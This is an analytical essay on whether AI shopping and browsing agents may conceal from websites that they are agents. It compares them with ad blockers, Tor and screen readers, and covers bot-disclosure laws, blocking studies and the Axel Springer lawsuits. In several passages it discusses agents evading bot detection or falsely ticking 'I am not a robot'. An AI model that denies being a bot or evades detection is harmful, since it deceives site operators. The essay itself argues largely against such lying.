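In 1797, Immanuel Kant and Benjamin Constant disagreed about whether it is permissible to lie to a murderer who comes to the door and asks where his intended victim is hiding. Constant argued that people owe the truth only to those who have a right to it, and that nobody has a right to a truth that harms others. Kant insisted that whoever can't avoid making a statement must make a true one, even to the murderer, because lies weaken the trust on which all agreements depend. He had been more lenient in his lectures. Mahon reports an example in which a thief grabs someone by the throat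 and demands to know where the victim's money is. Kant said that the victim doesn't lie if he answers "I have no money", since the thief knows that he has no right to demand the truth.

Under Kant's strict view, an agent may keep quiet about what it is but may not deny it. Constant's view would also allow a denial if the site operator had no right to know. His view works fairly well when a site turns people away because their browser is called Vivaldi, at least if the browser could have displayed the page properly. It is less clear that he would excuse an agent that lies to a shop about who is placing an order. That depends on whether the shop may treat customers with agents differently. Premise 3 of the argument for undisclosed agents denies that it may, so anyone who appeals to Constant needs to establish that premise first.

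Sissela Bok's *Lying* (1978) puts the burden of justifying any lie on the liar. Anyone tempted to lie should first look for a truthful alternative, and should then be able to defend the lie in public to reasonable people, including those it deceives. Her *Secrets* (1982) doesn't place the same initial burden on keeping a secret.

On this approach, a browser maker needs no special excuse for leaving an agent out of the browser's user-agent string, at least until someone has a good reason to know. An agent operator does need one if its agent ticks "I am not a robot" or denies being a bot. That excuse will be hard to find, because the agent can easily avoid lying by stopping, declining to answer, or asking its user what to do.

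### Servers and the people behind them

No human reads most web requests as they arrive, but a request may still deceive someone. On the traditional definition, people can't lie to a robot, but Mahon points out that they can lie to other people through a machine, for example by entering false answers to the questions on a bank's cash machine.

A site operator is in much the same position as the bank. She chooses the questions, and the server checks the answers in her absence. If an agent ticks her "I am not a robot" box, it answers her question falsely. Sending an ordinary browser string is a weaker case, because she may never have asked anything and may never form a belief about that visit. Deception in the usual sense requires a false belief, although someone can lie without being believed.

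Laws that require bots to disclose themselves mainly protect people who might mistake a machine for a human. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of AI systems that interact directly with natural persons to make sure those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless it is obvious. A web server isn't a natural person, so the rule doesn't seem to cover an agent that only loads pages and fills in forms, but it may well cover one that messages someone selling a bicycle.

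California's bot law, as enacted in 2018, defines "person" to include companies, so in principle a business could be the one deceived. But the law only prohibits using a bot to interact with a person in California with the intent to mislead that person about the bot's artificial identity. The purpose must also be to deceive the person about the content of the communication, in order to encourage a sale or influence a vote. A shopping agent that puts batteries in a basket doesn't obviously do this. The law also defines a bot as an automated account in which a person is responsible for almost none of the activity, which doesn't describe a customer's account that an agent uses occasionally. Neither law gives site operators a general right to know when software is visiting.

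### What ad blockers, screen readers and Tor do by default

Ad blockers and screen readers normally work with an ordinary browser and don't change its user-agent string. Both are passive non-disclosure and by default fall under the first of the five cases, along with Claude for Chrome. A browser with a built-in ad blocker can fall under the second case, as Brave does when it sends Chrome's user-agent string.

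Tor Browser is a modified version of Firefox that sends Firefox's user-agent string and tries to make its users look alike. It therefore belongs in the second case, with Vivaldi and Brave.

Ad blockers, Tor and screen readers don't normally have to imitate human input or deny being bots, because a human is using them. A blind person who ticks "I am not a robot" with a screen reader is telling the truth, as is a Tor user who ticks it. The comparison may help to defend an agent that says nothing, and perhaps one whose browser presents itself as Chrome, but it provides no precedent for an agent that claims to be human.

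## Whether disclosure leads to worse treatment, and when that is wrong

Premise 2 of the argument for undisclosed agents is that a site operator who learns that an agent is acting will treat its user worse. The obvious test is to send one agent to the same sites twice, once with its name showing and once without. Nobody seems to have published such a test for agents that act on a user's instruction, so the evidence has to come from studies that each answer part of the question.

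### How often sites refuse declared agents

de Valois-Franklin, Bogdan and colleagues (2026), in *Get In, Decide, Prove*, visited 555 websites on 30 September 2026 with two programs that gave the project's name in their User-Agent strings. One was a simple fetcher and the other a Chromium browser running without a visible window. The sites belonged to merchants that two payment processors had publicly named as clients, which favours large brands. Both programs could read the home page at 391 sites, and neither could at 105, or 18.9%. Some of those 105 simply didn't respond, but 76 sites (13.7% of the total) answered both programs with a challenge, a block page or an error. The share that neither program could read ran from 8% of sports and venue sites to 29% of retail sites and 43% of travel sites, though there were only 35 travel sites.

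These figures don't show that sites refused the programs because of the name. The researchers sent no undeclared program for comparison, and the sites might have turned away any unfamiliar automated visitor. Both programs declared themselves, yet 25 sites admitted the fetcher and refused the browser, while 10 did the reverse, so something besides the declaration mattered at those sites. Neither program signed its requests or was registered with a bot detection service, and more sites might admit a well-known agent that does sign.

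The same researchers examined four large merchants more closely. Three blocked both declared programs from their pages with offers, but those pages opened normally in a browser that an AI assistant was operating on a person's own device. That browser sent its ordinary User-Agent string. Premise 2 predicts this result, but the person was also present and approving each step, so the visits differed in more than the declaration.

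The best figures on undeclared agents come from *Beyond the Landing Page* (Sakib, Akram and colleagues, 2026). The researchers ran two AI agents and several conventional crawlers on 2,000 popular websites and had 26 people browse some of the same sites. They do not describe any of the programs as announcing itself. On the landing pages that both people and programs visited, sites refused 3.0% of the people's visits, 3.5% of the agents' and between 4.3% and 7.8% of the crawlers'. On later pages, sites refused at most 0.4% of the people's visits and none of the agents'.

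The difference between 3.5% and 13.7% is not a reliable measure of how much disclosure increases refusals, because the two studies used different sites and programs and counted refusals differently. Sakib and colleagues also found that the choice of automation software made a large difference. When they replaced a standard tool with a version modified to be harder to detect, most of the extra refusals on later pages disappeared. No AI was involved in that comparison, so being hard to recognise helps other automated visitors too.

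Better evidence that sites react to particular names comes from crawlers that collect pages in bulk. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) examined how news sites responded to two crawler names associated with Anthropic. Of the reputable sites, 711 (24.8%) appeared to block ClaudeBot and 516 (18.0%) Anthropic-AI, including 486 that appeared to block both. So 225 seem to have blocked only ClaudeBot, and 30 only Anthropic-AI. These percentages can't be applied to agents, because a publisher may object to a crawler for reasons that don't apply to an agent fetching one article for one reader.

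Since 15 September 2026, domains that newly join Cloudflare's network have by default blocked bots in the "Agent" category on pages that display ads. Cloudflare (2026) defines this category as chatbot fetchers and agents that operate a browser for someone. Search crawlers are still allowed. Lee and Becker explain in *Your site, your rules* that an ad signals that the owner wanted a person to see the page. Cloudflare used to admit "Verified" bots by default if their operators had shown that they represent themselves honestly. Now the site owner's choice for each category decides whether a verified bot gets in.

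Cloudflare still blocks unverified bots by default. An agent that hides avoids the block unless Cloudflare recognises it anyway, so an operator who wants to reach as many pages as possible has a good reason not to disclose the agent.

### Prices and content

Online shops sometimes charge different people different prices for the same goods. *Instacart may be jacking up your grocery prices using AI, study shows* (Lozo, 2025) reports on experiments with such pricing involving human shoppers. There seems to be no published audit of the prices shops show to declared agents, so the fear that agents' users would pay more is still speculation.

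A shop could profit from recognising an agent, though. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) measures how strongly marketing cues, such as a claim that an item is scarce, sway an AI shopper, and expresses each cue's effect as the price premium that would cancel it out. It does the same for the order in which options appear, which the platform controls. A shop that could identify agents could show these cues only to them, without irritating its human customers. A site can also serve a recognised agent a page meant to mislead it, as *A Whole New World* (2025) describes. An agent that does not disclose that it is an agent avoids this targeting but still encounters anything the shop shows to everyone.

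Treating agents differently doesn't always hurt their users. Kessler (2026), who writes for an agency that manages sellers' accounts on Amazon, reports in *A Federal Court Just Let AI Agents Shop Amazon on Your Behalf* that Amazon told the court it removes automated agents' ad views from the count before billing advertisers. Customers lose nothing when their agents' views are removed.

### What declared agents get in return

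Defenders of disclosure say it should bring benefits too. Lee and Becker want a web where honesty about what a bot does "earns you more access, not less". The reward is currently modest, since Cloudflare's Verified status makes a bot eligible for admission but doesn't guarantee it. Losing that status is a real penalty, because Cloudflare serves more than 20% of web domains.

Some businesses offer agents a dedicated interface. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) notes that in September 2025 OpenAI announced Instant Checkout, which let people buy inside ChatGPT, and a protocol for such purchases. A year later, few merchants had adopted the rival Universal Commerce Protocol. De Valois-Franklin and colleagues found a profile under that protocol at 28 of the 429 sites they could check, and 21 of those profiles pointed to shops on a single hosting platform. More sites, 108 of 456, published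 llms.txt, a file meant to guide language models around a site. But an agent can usually read that file without identifying itself, and at 12 of the sites that published one, neither declared program could read the home page.

Disclosure could also help when an order goes wrong. Card networks have begun to add ways to identify agents and record what the shopper authorised, which would be useful evidence if she disputed a charge. These records exist only where merchants have adopted the systems. De Valois-Franklin and colleagues examined four merchants closely and saw no merchant-signed offer before the point of purchase, so the agent's own record was the only evidence of the terms it had seen.

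There is little evidence that sites serve cleaner pages to declared agents, and no published study has measured whether they allow them more requests. In a separate assessment of 330 merchants, de Valois-Franklin and colleagues' declared fetcher could establish the full price, including tax and delivery, at only 18. The researchers' automated rules were sometimes too strict, but the fetcher usually failed because the pages didn't give the tax. For now, an agent that declares itself risks being blocked, and few sites offer it any benefit in return.

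### Neutral and wrongful discrimination

According to Premise 3, site operators aren't entitled to treat users worse for using agents. Its defenders often call such treatment discrimination, which can mean either treating people differently or doing so wrongfully. A cinema that gives students a discount discriminates in the first sense, but few people think it wrongs its other customers.

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on discrimination, Andrew Altman connects the wrongful sense of the term to disadvantages that people suffer because they belong to a socially salient group. Roughly, a group is salient if belonging to it affects how others treat someone in many parts of life. Race and sex meet this test, but using the Comet browser doesn't, because employers, landlords and police officers don't know or care which browser someone uses.

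Deborah Hellman argues in *When Is Discrimination Wrong?* (2008) that distinguishing between people is wrong when it demeans them. If a school principal seats pupils by the first letter of their surnames, this demeans nobody, but seating Black pupils on the left and white pupils on the right is demeaning because of the history of segregation, even if the seats are equally good. A message saying a shop doesn't accept AI agents is annoying, but it doesn't usually treat the customer as an inferior.

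Benjamin Eidelson argues in *Discrimination and Disrespect* (2015) that discrimination is wrong when it fails to respect someone as a person. This can mean giving her interests too little weight, or ignoring what she has made of her own life and judging her only by her group. The second idea gives someone who uses an AI agent somewhat stronger grounds for complaint, because a site operator who blocks every agent judges her careful one by the behaviour of other people's reckless ones. But the operator can hardly assess her agent individually if it looks like all the others, and this is harder still if it hides that it is an agent.

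Treating people worse because of the software they choose is not normally wrongful discrimination in itself. The fact that people can change their software doesn't fully explain why, because people can also change their religion, and a shop that turns away Muslims still wrongs them.

The complaint is much stronger when software serves as a proxy for a protected trait. *Private Again* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) describes how companies have used neutral-looking traits as such proxies, and how a pricing model can come to use one simply because it predicts well. If a bank learns that most of its customers who use agents are over seventy, and blocks agents to get rid of those customers, it is discriminating by age, whatever reason it gives for the block. If the bank has no such aim but the block still mostly affects older customers, it should at least have to show a good reason and look for a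 less harmful rule. A block that shuts out disabled people who depend on agents raises the same concern.

An agent's identity can also reveal something about its user's income. Perplexity launched Comet in July 2025 only for subscribers paying $200 a month, then made it free in October. In between, a shop that saw Comet named in a User-Agent string could have inferred that the customer could afford an expensive subscription. Income isn't usually a protected trait, but the customer has an ordinary reason to hide it from someone who is setting her price.

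Mukherjee and Chang think agents could prevent much discrimination by hiding the customer. They imagine an agent that shops from its own account, pays with a single-use card and sends the goods to a parcel locker. The shop can't discriminate by race if it has no way to infer the buyer's race. They add that the same anonymity would destroy the records victims need to prove discrimination. This is a good argument for hiding the person, but it gives little support to Comet, which hides only the software when it shops from a logged-in Amazon account.

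### Four reasons for turning agents away

A refusal can be unfair without being wrongful discrimination. It might break a promise to a customer, for example, or exist only to protect a company from competition. Whether premise 3 holds therefore depends on why the site operator refuses.

Advertisers pay for views by people, so someone has to tell agents from people to count views accurately. Digital Content Next, a trade body whose members include the New York Times and the Guardian, made this point in a brief supporting Amazon. According to PPC Land (2026), it said that Salon had lost an advertiser worried about non-human visits, although those included bots and scrapers of every kind. This is a reason for agents to disclose themselves, because an advertiser may otherwise pay for an ad that nobody saw. It doesn't require sites to block agents, since a site operator could admit a disclosed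 agent and leave it out of the count.

The other concern is that customers with agents won't look at the ads. That is a weak reason for a shop to refuse someone who is trying to buy, because it still earns money from the sale. A newspaper that gives its articles away has a better reason, because it may earn nothing from an agent's visit. Hiding the use of an agent is easier to defend at the shop than at the newspaper, but even at the shop it misleads advertisers unless the shop can filter out the agent's ad views.

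Amazon has its own shopping assistant, Alexa for Shopping, which according to Kessler appears in the main search bar and carries advertising. The strongest case for secrecy would arise if Amazon admitted its own assistant and blocked an equally safe one from Perplexity, because the customer would lose a useful tool for reasons unrelated to her behaviour or the agent's. Educated Guesswork gives a reason to be suspicious of security warnings in this setting, since Amazon once warned its customers that Honey, a browser extension that finds coupons, was a security risk. But a company with a bad motive can still raise a valid safety concern, and Perplexity's Comet is exposed to prompt injection.

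Even here, the argument may justify less secrecy than Perplexity wants. If a shop singles out one company's agent, that agent can avoid the unfair treatment by identifying itself as an AI agent without naming the company. It needs to hide that it is an agent only if the shop blocks every agent except the shop's own.

A volunteer who pays to run a bird-watching forum may block agents because automated traffic has become expensive. This insults nobody, and her reason concerns something agents may actually do. An agent that hides to get in adds to the cost she is trying to avoid, so this case doesn't support secrecy. Her rule may be too broad, because one agent opening one page costs about as much as one reader. But the simple controls Cloudflare gives all customers sort AI visitors only into search, agents and training. A volunteer who uses them can't easily admit considerate agents and keep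 out the rest, so more precise controls would help more than hiding.

When a popular concert goes on sale, a program can find and claim seats faster than people can. A seller who bans agents during the sale protects the other fans, who have agreed to wait in the same queue. Someone who secretly uses an agent takes a seat from one of them, even if she wants only one ticket for herself. Secrecy is hardest to justify here because it harms people who have done nothing to her. If she can't use the booking page by hand, the seller should make an exception for her, but that doesn't justify letting everyone hide their agents.

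### How hiding and blocking feed each other

Suppose sites refuse agents that give their names. Agent operators can then drop the names, as Vivaldi did with its browser. Site operators who still want to keep agents out then examine every visitor's browser fingerprint and behaviour, or ask more people to log in. Some people fail these checks because their browsers are unusual, as Tor users often do. Agent operators learn to pass the checks, and site operators make the checks stricter.

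*Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens* (2026) used unique markers on test websites to trace which visitors supplied material to AI chatbots. Those supplying the chatbot Grok had identified themselves as Googlebot, Chrome and Safari. A site operator who blocked every visitor identifying itself as Chrome would lose most of her readers, and blocking Googlebot would remove her site from Google's search results.

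Site operators could also become stricter. One study described in *Detecting Bot Detection* (2026) found bot detection on about 15,700 of the top 100,000 sites. Another crawled the top 10,000 and found only 291 that blocked its crawler. The studies aren't directly comparable, but many sites apparently look for bots without acting on what they find. Those sites could start refusing visitors without installing anything new.

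Bot checks already burden people who don't use agents. Participants in a study by Sakib and colleagues encountered hidden bot checks on 9 to 12% of the pages they visited. Nobody has shown that undisclosed AI agents are responsible for these checks, which sites used against fraud and scraping long before such agents appeared. Digital Content Next fears an "arms race" in which publishers keep paying for better detection.

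Undisclosed browsing could eventually lead site operators to demand proof that a visitor is using approved software or that a person stands behind it. *Clear Human Web* (2026) proposes a web where a person vouches for every client. Educated Guesswork objects to systems that certify a visitor's software to the site, because they let sites stop people from running the software of their choice. Defenders of undisclosed agents value that freedom highly, so they have their own reason to worry that hiding will lead to such demands.

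No agent operator can stop the process alone. If Perplexity declared Comet everywhere, it would lose access to some sites while its hidden competitors kept theirs. Site operators can't stop it alone either, because one who admits declared agents still has to deal with the hidden ones. Even if every agent declared itself, users would benefit only if site operators then judged agents by what they do. But on pages with ads, Cloudflare's new default blocks honest agents along with the rest. Lee and Becker concede that a system built on trusted identities may not extend beyond "the users who can afford to be identifiable", and suggest that private ways of limiting request rates could help.

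## Ad blockers and control over a page once it has arrived

A news page usually arrives in pieces. The browser first fetches a file from the publisher's server. This file contains the text of the article and the addresses of other things to load, including advertisements, which are often stored on other companies' servers. The browser uses the file to build a model of the page in memory, adds colours and positions, and draws the result on the screen.

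An ad blocker acts after the browser has received the page's first file. Adblock Plus, a browser extension from the German company Eyeo, uses filter lists, which contain the server addresses of unwanted ads and features that ad files tend to share. According to *Werbeblocker IV* (2025), a judgment by the Bundesgerichtshof, Germany's highest civil court, the extension can either stop the browser from requesting an ad or let the ad load into memory and then hide it. The publisher's copy of the page doesn't change, so readers without a blocker still see the ads.

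Ad blockers don't send sites a notice that they are running, but publishers can often detect them because the publishers' own scripts also run on the page. For example, a script can add an empty box with a name that filter lists usually hide, then check whether the box is still visible. Many sites then ask the reader to turn her blocker off, and some withhold the article until she does. Some filter lists include rules that disable these checks.

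The usual defence of ad blocking is that people decide what their own computers load and display. A newspaper can include a motoring supplement, but it can't make anyone open it. On this view, a reader needn't tell the publisher about her ad blocker because it only affects what her own screen shows, and she doesn't need the publisher's permission to change that. This reasoning applies even if the publisher would treat her well if he knew.

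### Buying a pack of batteries

Suppose a customer asks her agent to buy a pack of twelve AA batteries for under $15. The table sorts the agent's steps by whether the defence of ad blocking applies to them.

| What the agent does | Where it takes effect | Covered? |
|---|---|---|
| Requests the search results | The shop's server | No |
| Skips the sponsored products | The customer's side | Yes |
| Ranks the rest by price per battery | The customer's side | Yes |
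| Opens eight product pages to compare them | The shop's server | No |
| Summarises the reviews for her | The customer's side | Yes |
| Puts a pack in the basket | The shop's records | No |
| Places the order | Her bank and the shop's warehouse | No |
| Posts a review a week later | The shop's site, where other customers read it | No |

If the answer is no, the customer needs another reason for not disclosing the agent, such as having an account and authorising the purchase. The agent hasn't necessarily done anything wrong, because people routinely request pages and place orders without explaining how.

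An ad blocker only removes requests, while an agent adds them. The eight product pages take very little of the shop's computing power to serve, and a careful shopper might have opened them herself. But the agent is still using the shop's computers, and a right to control one's own screen doesn't include a right to use other people's computers.

The three steps marked "yes" also differ somewhat from ad blocking. An ad blocker can check a page against a list on the user's machine, whereas most agents send the page's contents to a company's servers. A publisher might reasonably object to an AI company receiving its articles this way. A shop that wants customers to see sponsored batteries has less to complain about, since a customer could read the results to her brother over the phone and let him choose.

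Mistakes by ad blockers and agents also have different effects. In 2016 a faulty entry in a filter list made Adblock Plus hide some editorial content from readers of one of Axel Springer's websites. If an agent mistakenly orders twelve packs of twelve batteries, the shop ships 144 and probably has to take most of them back.

Browsers that fill in a saved address are a closer precedent for the later steps. They change what the shop receives, and nobody expects them to disclose this. However, the customer normally sees the completed form and submits it herself.

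### Ignoring what the site wants

Amazon doesn't want undisclosed agents in its shop and may lose advertising income because of them. Ad blockers also cost publishers money, and people keep using them after publishers ask them to stop. Some blockers are designed to escape detection. Yet few people think readers should have to declare an ad blocker whenever they open a page. So users don't have a duty to disclose software just because a site doesn't want it and loses money from it.

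The comparison with ad blockers helps agents most on the question of who controls a page once it has arrived. An agent that skips a shop's sponsored products is doing something an ad blocker could also do, so the shop's complaint would apply to both. The agent may also inflate advertisers' view counts, as an ad blocker can when it hides an ad that has already loaded. A blocker that stops the ad from being requested doesn't mislead the advertiser in this way, because there is no view to count.

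Rescorla relies on the same intuition on Educated Guesswork, where he imagines a site that bans ad blockers and sues the maker of Brave. He can see why a site would rather sue one company than pursue each customer separately. But he thinks it conflicts with the open web for a site to use its terms to dictate what software people read it with, or to hold the maker responsible for a choice that the user made.

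The second objection is about whom to sue, and even if it succeeds, the customer might still owe the shop an answer. The first objection has force largely because a ban on ad blockers restricts what readers can do on their own computers. A term requiring customers to mark orders placed by software would instead govern something that happens at the shop, so people can consistently reject the ban and accept this rule. The hypothetical is therefore a good argument against a shop that wants to control how its search results appear, but a weaker one against a shop that wants to know what is using its checkout.

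### Axel Springer's lawsuits against Eyeo

In a footnote, Rescorla mentions a real case that comes close to his hypothetical. Axel Springer, the German publisher of the newspaper *Bild*, has spent years trying to stop Eyeo from offering Adblock Plus. Springer objects to the blocking rather than to the extension hiding itself, and would presumably object just as much if every blocker announced itself.

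Springer first relied on unfair competition law. The Bundesgerichtshof dismissed that claim in April 2018, so ad blockers remained freely available in Germany, as DW's *Top German court rules online ad blockers legal* (2018) reported. Universität Potsdam's law exam *Schwerpunktklausur SPB III* (2020) reproduces much of the court's reasoning. Springer argued that Eyeo was deliberately obstructing a competitor. The judges disagreed, because Eyeo only supplied a product and each user decided whether to install and use it. Springer claimed that 99% of users never changed the settings Eyeo had chosen. The judges held that even if this was true, the decision was still the user's.

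The judges also weighed Springer's press freedom, both companies' freedom to do business, and readers' interest in avoiding intrusive ads. Springer said that ad blocking would destroy free journalism paid for by advertising. The judges saw no evidence that it would drive all such journalism from the market, and added that competition law doesn't exist to preserve established business models.

Springer then turned to copyright, according to heise online's *Copyright*. Springer argued that the code of its web pages is a computer program, and that Adblock Plus alters this program without permission by changing the structures the browser builds from the code. A Hamburg court rejected the claim in January 2022. Eyeo warned in *Landgericht Hamburg weist Klage der Axel Springer SE ab* (2022) that Springer's theory would also have made translation tools and aids for blind people copyright infringements.

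In August 2023, a Hamburg appeal court also sided with Eyeo. It held that Springer had put its pages online without restrictions and had thereby consented to readers' computers storing them. It also held that the ad blocker left Springer's files unchanged, because the extension affects only temporary structures that the browser computes to display the page, and these aren't part of Springer's program.

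On 31 July 2025 the Bundesgerichtshof set aside the part of this decision about altering the program, without ruling that ad blocking infringes copyright. It found the appeal court's reasoning unclear and partly contradictory. The appeal court had said that Adblock Plus interfered only with the running of the program, but also that it overwrote some of Springer's commands and changed code. The appeal court also hadn't specified which code it assumed to be protected, or dealt with Springer's argument that a browser is a virtual machine (a computer simulated in software) and runs on an intermediate code that may itself deserve protection.

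The appeal court now has to examine that argument. In October 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case brought by Sony, that copyright protects a program's source code and object code (the version a machine runs) but not what the program does. Springer says its case is different because Adblock Plus changes code, whereas the product in Sony's case changed only the program's variable data. Even if Springer is right, the alteration might still be lawful because Springer consented to it or because an exception applies. The judges would also have to decide whether Eyeo is responsible for what its users' browsers do. The free-software campaign group FSFE (2025) sees the case as another attack on users' freedom. The Hamburg court doesn't seem to have ruled again since.

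If Springer wins, the ruling could affect the part of an agent's work that the analogy with ad blockers best supports. A browser that removed sponsored products from the screen, or moved them down the page, might be altering protected code in the same way as an ad blocker. An agent that only read the page and ignored those products would alter nothing, so it should be safer than an ad blocker under copyright law. But whichever side wins, the ruling would do little to settle whether an agent may place an order without identifying itself.

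### Acceptable Ads

Adblock Plus lets some ads through. According to JD Supra's *German Federal Court*, its developer, Eyeo, began offering advertisers paid places on a list of exceptions in 2011, under a programme called Acceptable Ads. The extension had over 100 million users worldwide when JD Supra described the 2018 ruling. Eyeo earns its revenue from these exceptions, according to the legal blog MediaWrites, so its business depends on websites continuing to carry ads.

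Eyeo ships the extension with the exceptions switched on. Users can change the setting to block these ads too, as the law firm Gowling WLG notes, but Eyeo seems to have sole discretion over which ads count as acceptable. If Springer's figure of 99% is roughly right, Eyeo makes that choice for almost all users.

An appeal court in Cologne had found this business model unlawful because it put improper pressure on advertisers. In 2018 the Bundesgerichtshof agreed that Eyeo was in a powerful position, since it had contracts with Google, Amazon and Yahoo and by its own account ran on more than 9.5 million devices. But it overturned the Cologne ruling because experienced companies could still decide for themselves whether to pay. In October 2019, however, in a competition case brought by another media group, the same court held that an ad blocker's provider dominates the market for access to its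 users if websites have no other economically sensible way to reach them (Bundesgerichtshof (2019)). It sent the case back to the appeal court. The European Audiovisual Observatory, a Council of Europe body, notes that a finding of dominance could ultimately lead to the ad blocker being declared unlawful.

Eyeo has presented the dispute as a fight for its users. On the day Eyeo won, Adblock Plus (2018) announced on its blog that the court had "upheld the right every internet citizen possesses to block unwanted advertising online". That overstates the ruling. The court refused to ban a product, and it said that people who choose an ad-funded site have no claim to be spared its ads. In the same post, Adblock Plus also welcomed the court's approval of the exceptions, which let ads through to users and earn Eyeo money.

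Acceptable Ads may still suit many users. Someone who hates flashing banners might not mind a small text ad, particularly if it keeps a newspaper free. But the programme gives Eyeo its own interest in what users see, even though it markets the extension as a way for them to take control. The maker of a shopping agent could acquire a similar interest by selling places in the agent's rankings. This would be harder to notice, because a customer can see an ad that gets through a blocker but may never see a cheaper battery that the agent passed over.

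### Turning away readers with ad blockers

The judges who ruled for Eyeo in 2018 also thought that Springer could protect itself by charging for its articles or by using the tool it had for shutting out readers with ad blockers. They said that a publisher that takes no technical measures against ad blockers can't insist that readers look at its ads or browse without a blocker.

This is a problem for the argument for undisclosed agents. Its third premise is that a site operator isn't entitled to treat people worse for using an agent, and its fourth is that people may keep quiet about ad blockers for the same reason. But the court treated turning away people with ad blockers as legitimate. If it was right, readers may keep quiet about their ad blockers even though publishers may refuse to serve them. Their silence must then be justified by something other than the unfairness of a refusal, plausibly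 their control over their own screens. Someone could reject the court's view and say that publishers must admit everybody, but that claim is much more controversial than the familiar one that people may use ad blockers.

A publisher can turn away only the readers it can recognise. Springer's tool evidently recognised at least some ad blockers, while Cloudflare's free controls did poorly against AI agents in the tests described earlier. A shop that can't tell which customers are using agents therefore lacks the remedy that the court relied on when it accepted undisclosed ad blocking. Defenders of agents may answer that the shop should build better detection, as publishers did. That is reasonable if they accept that the shop may then refuse the agents it finds.

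The 2018 ruling also left open whether an ad blocker may bypass a publisher's defences, because nobody had established that Adblock Plus did so. A lower court in Hamburg had considered that question in 2016, after a man published a video and code showing how to get round *Bild*'s barrier against ad blockers. It held that the barrier was an effective technical protection measure and that distributing the code broke copyright law, according to CYRILLA's *Bild GmbH & Co. KG v. Tobias Richter*. The case concerned someone who distributed the method, so it doesn't settle what an individual reader may do, but it doesn't help a company that builds evasion into its product.

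The defence of ad blocking would fully cover an AI browser that filtered, sorted and summarised the pages its user opened and left the buying to her. It covers only part of what Comet does when it shops. Once Comet puts an item in the basket, Perplexity has to rely on the claim that the agent shares its user's permissions. Ad blockers never buy anything, so the defence of ad blocking doesn't support that claim.

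## Tor and the difference between hiding a person and hiding a kind of visitor

When a nurse opens a page about bankruptcy in Tor Browser, the software picks three relays, which are computers that volunteers run, and wraps her request in three layers of encryption. Each relay removes one layer and passes the request on. The entry relay can identify her IP address but not the site she wants. The middle relay can identify only the relays on either side of it. The exit relay contacts the website, so the site operator sees that relay's address instead of the nurse's. No single relay has both her address and the site's.

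Hiding a Tor user's IP address would achieve little if her browser's fingerprint identified her, so Tor Browser's developers try to give every user the same fingerprint. She also shares the exit relay with many strangers, so a site operator who sees two visits from that relay can't easily tell whether one person made both.

The site operator can still tell that she is using Tor. As Khattak, Fifield and colleagues explain in *Do You See What I See?* (2016), Tor's software needs the relays' addresses to build a route, so the network publishes them in a directory that anyone can download. The Tor Project, which develops the software, also ran a lookup service that listed the addresses Tor traffic actually came from. Tor didn't need this service to work. The Tor Project ran it so that site operators who blocked Tor would miss fewer relays and shut out fewer people who weren't using it.

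Tor Browser sends Firefox's User-Agent string, so a site operator who never checks IP addresses may mistake a Tor user for an ordinary Firefox user. But an operator can look up the visitor's address in a public list of Tor exit relays. No such list exists for the home addresses that Comet uses.

Tor does hide from governments that a visitor is using Tor. Some governments block Tor by blocking its entry relays, so the Tor Project keeps certain entry points, called bridges, off the public list and gives their addresses to people in censored countries. Additional software can disguise the traffic as well. But a request that enters through a bridge still leaves through a listed exit relay, so the website can still tell that it came through Tor. Bridges therefore help only against censors, who block readers from sites that would serve them. Bentham's Gaze's *"Do you see what I see?" ask Tor users*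 distinguishes this from "publisher-side blocking", where the site itself turns the reader away.

Tor therefore hides the person but largely discloses what kind of visitor she is. When Comet shops from a logged-in Amazon account, it identifies the customer but hides that an agent is acting. Tor stops others from tracing its users, but Amazon already knows who a logged-in customer is, so disclosing the agent doesn't help Amazon trace her. On a site where she hasn't logged in, the disclosure adds one fact to her browser's fingerprint. That fact reveals little if millions of people use agents and rather more if she uses a rare one, but the agent can avoid most of this problem by disclosing that it is an agent without naming the product. So although Tor is a good precedent for hiding who the user is, it is a poor one for hiding that an agent is acting.

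### What site operators did with the list

Being recognisable has shut Tor's users out of many websites and other servers. Khattak and colleagues tried to connect to nearly every address on the IPv4 internet, once from Tor exit relays and once from other computers. At least 1.3 million addresses that accepted the other connections refused the ones from Tor. They then requested the home pages of the 1,000 most popular websites through every exit relay and found that at least 3.67% of the sites blocked Tor users. No site blocked every relay, but Yelp blocked up to about 70% of them. More than 700 sites blocked none.

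Testing only home pages can miss some blocking. Google's home page opened through every relay, but Google refused searches from 23 to 40% of them, depending on the day. Khattak and colleagues also used records from volunteers whose computers had requested the same pages with and without Tor, a few seconds apart. Only the Tor request failed in 6.8% of the 1.7 million pairs, while only the non-Tor request failed in 1.8%. The volunteers' software was a simple automated program, so some sites may have been refusing bots rather than Tor.

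Singh, Nithyanand and colleagues (2017) argued in *Characterizing the Nature and Dynamics of Tor Exit Blocking* that the earlier crawler had underestimated how often sites block Tor, because it didn't run scripts, which made it look like a bot, and it missed block pages that servers label as successful responses. Their own program operated a real Firefox browser and compared screenshots. Across 110 exit relays and the 500 most popular sites, it met a block or an extra hurdle, such as a CAPTCHA, on 20% of front-page loads. On the 62 sites where it could try logging in, the rate was 17% for the front page alone and almost 25% with login attempts included.

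In an experiment close to one that nobody has run for AI agents, the same researchers set up new exit relays at addresses that no exit relay had used before. Popular sites discriminated against them on 9 to 10% of page loads the day before the Tor directory listed them as exits, 17 to 21% on the day of the listing, and about 25% four weeks later. The researchers also switched to a better crawler on the day of the listing, which accounts for part of the first jump. Even so, the addresses appeared on commercial blacklists almost at once, before they could have earned much of a reputation.

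A label alone can evidently bring worse treatment, but it doesn't explain all the blocking. Only 7% of the blacklists that Singh and colleagues studied listed exit relays by policy. Most of the others reacted to abuse, and since everyone using a relay shares its address, one spammer can get thousands of readers blocked. By the time of the study, 88% of Tor relays were on at least one blacklist.

### The 94% dispute

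Cloudflare was the largest source of Tor blocking in the volunteers' records. In March 2016 its chief executive, Matthew Prince, wrote in *The Trouble with Tor* that 94% of the requests Cloudflare received through Tor were "per se malicious". He meant automated requests designed to harm Cloudflare's customers, such as comment spam, fraudulent clicks on ads and attempts to break into accounts.

Prince said that Cloudflare gave every IP address a threat score and hadn't singled out Tor. Exit relays scored badly because of the abuse they carried. Someone in a café that hackers also use can avoid the café's bad score if Cloudflare recognises her browser from her good behaviour elsewhere. Tor Browser prevents this recognition. Prince thought Cloudflare could probably get round that protection but considered doing so "creepy", so Cloudflare gave Tor users CAPTCHAs instead.

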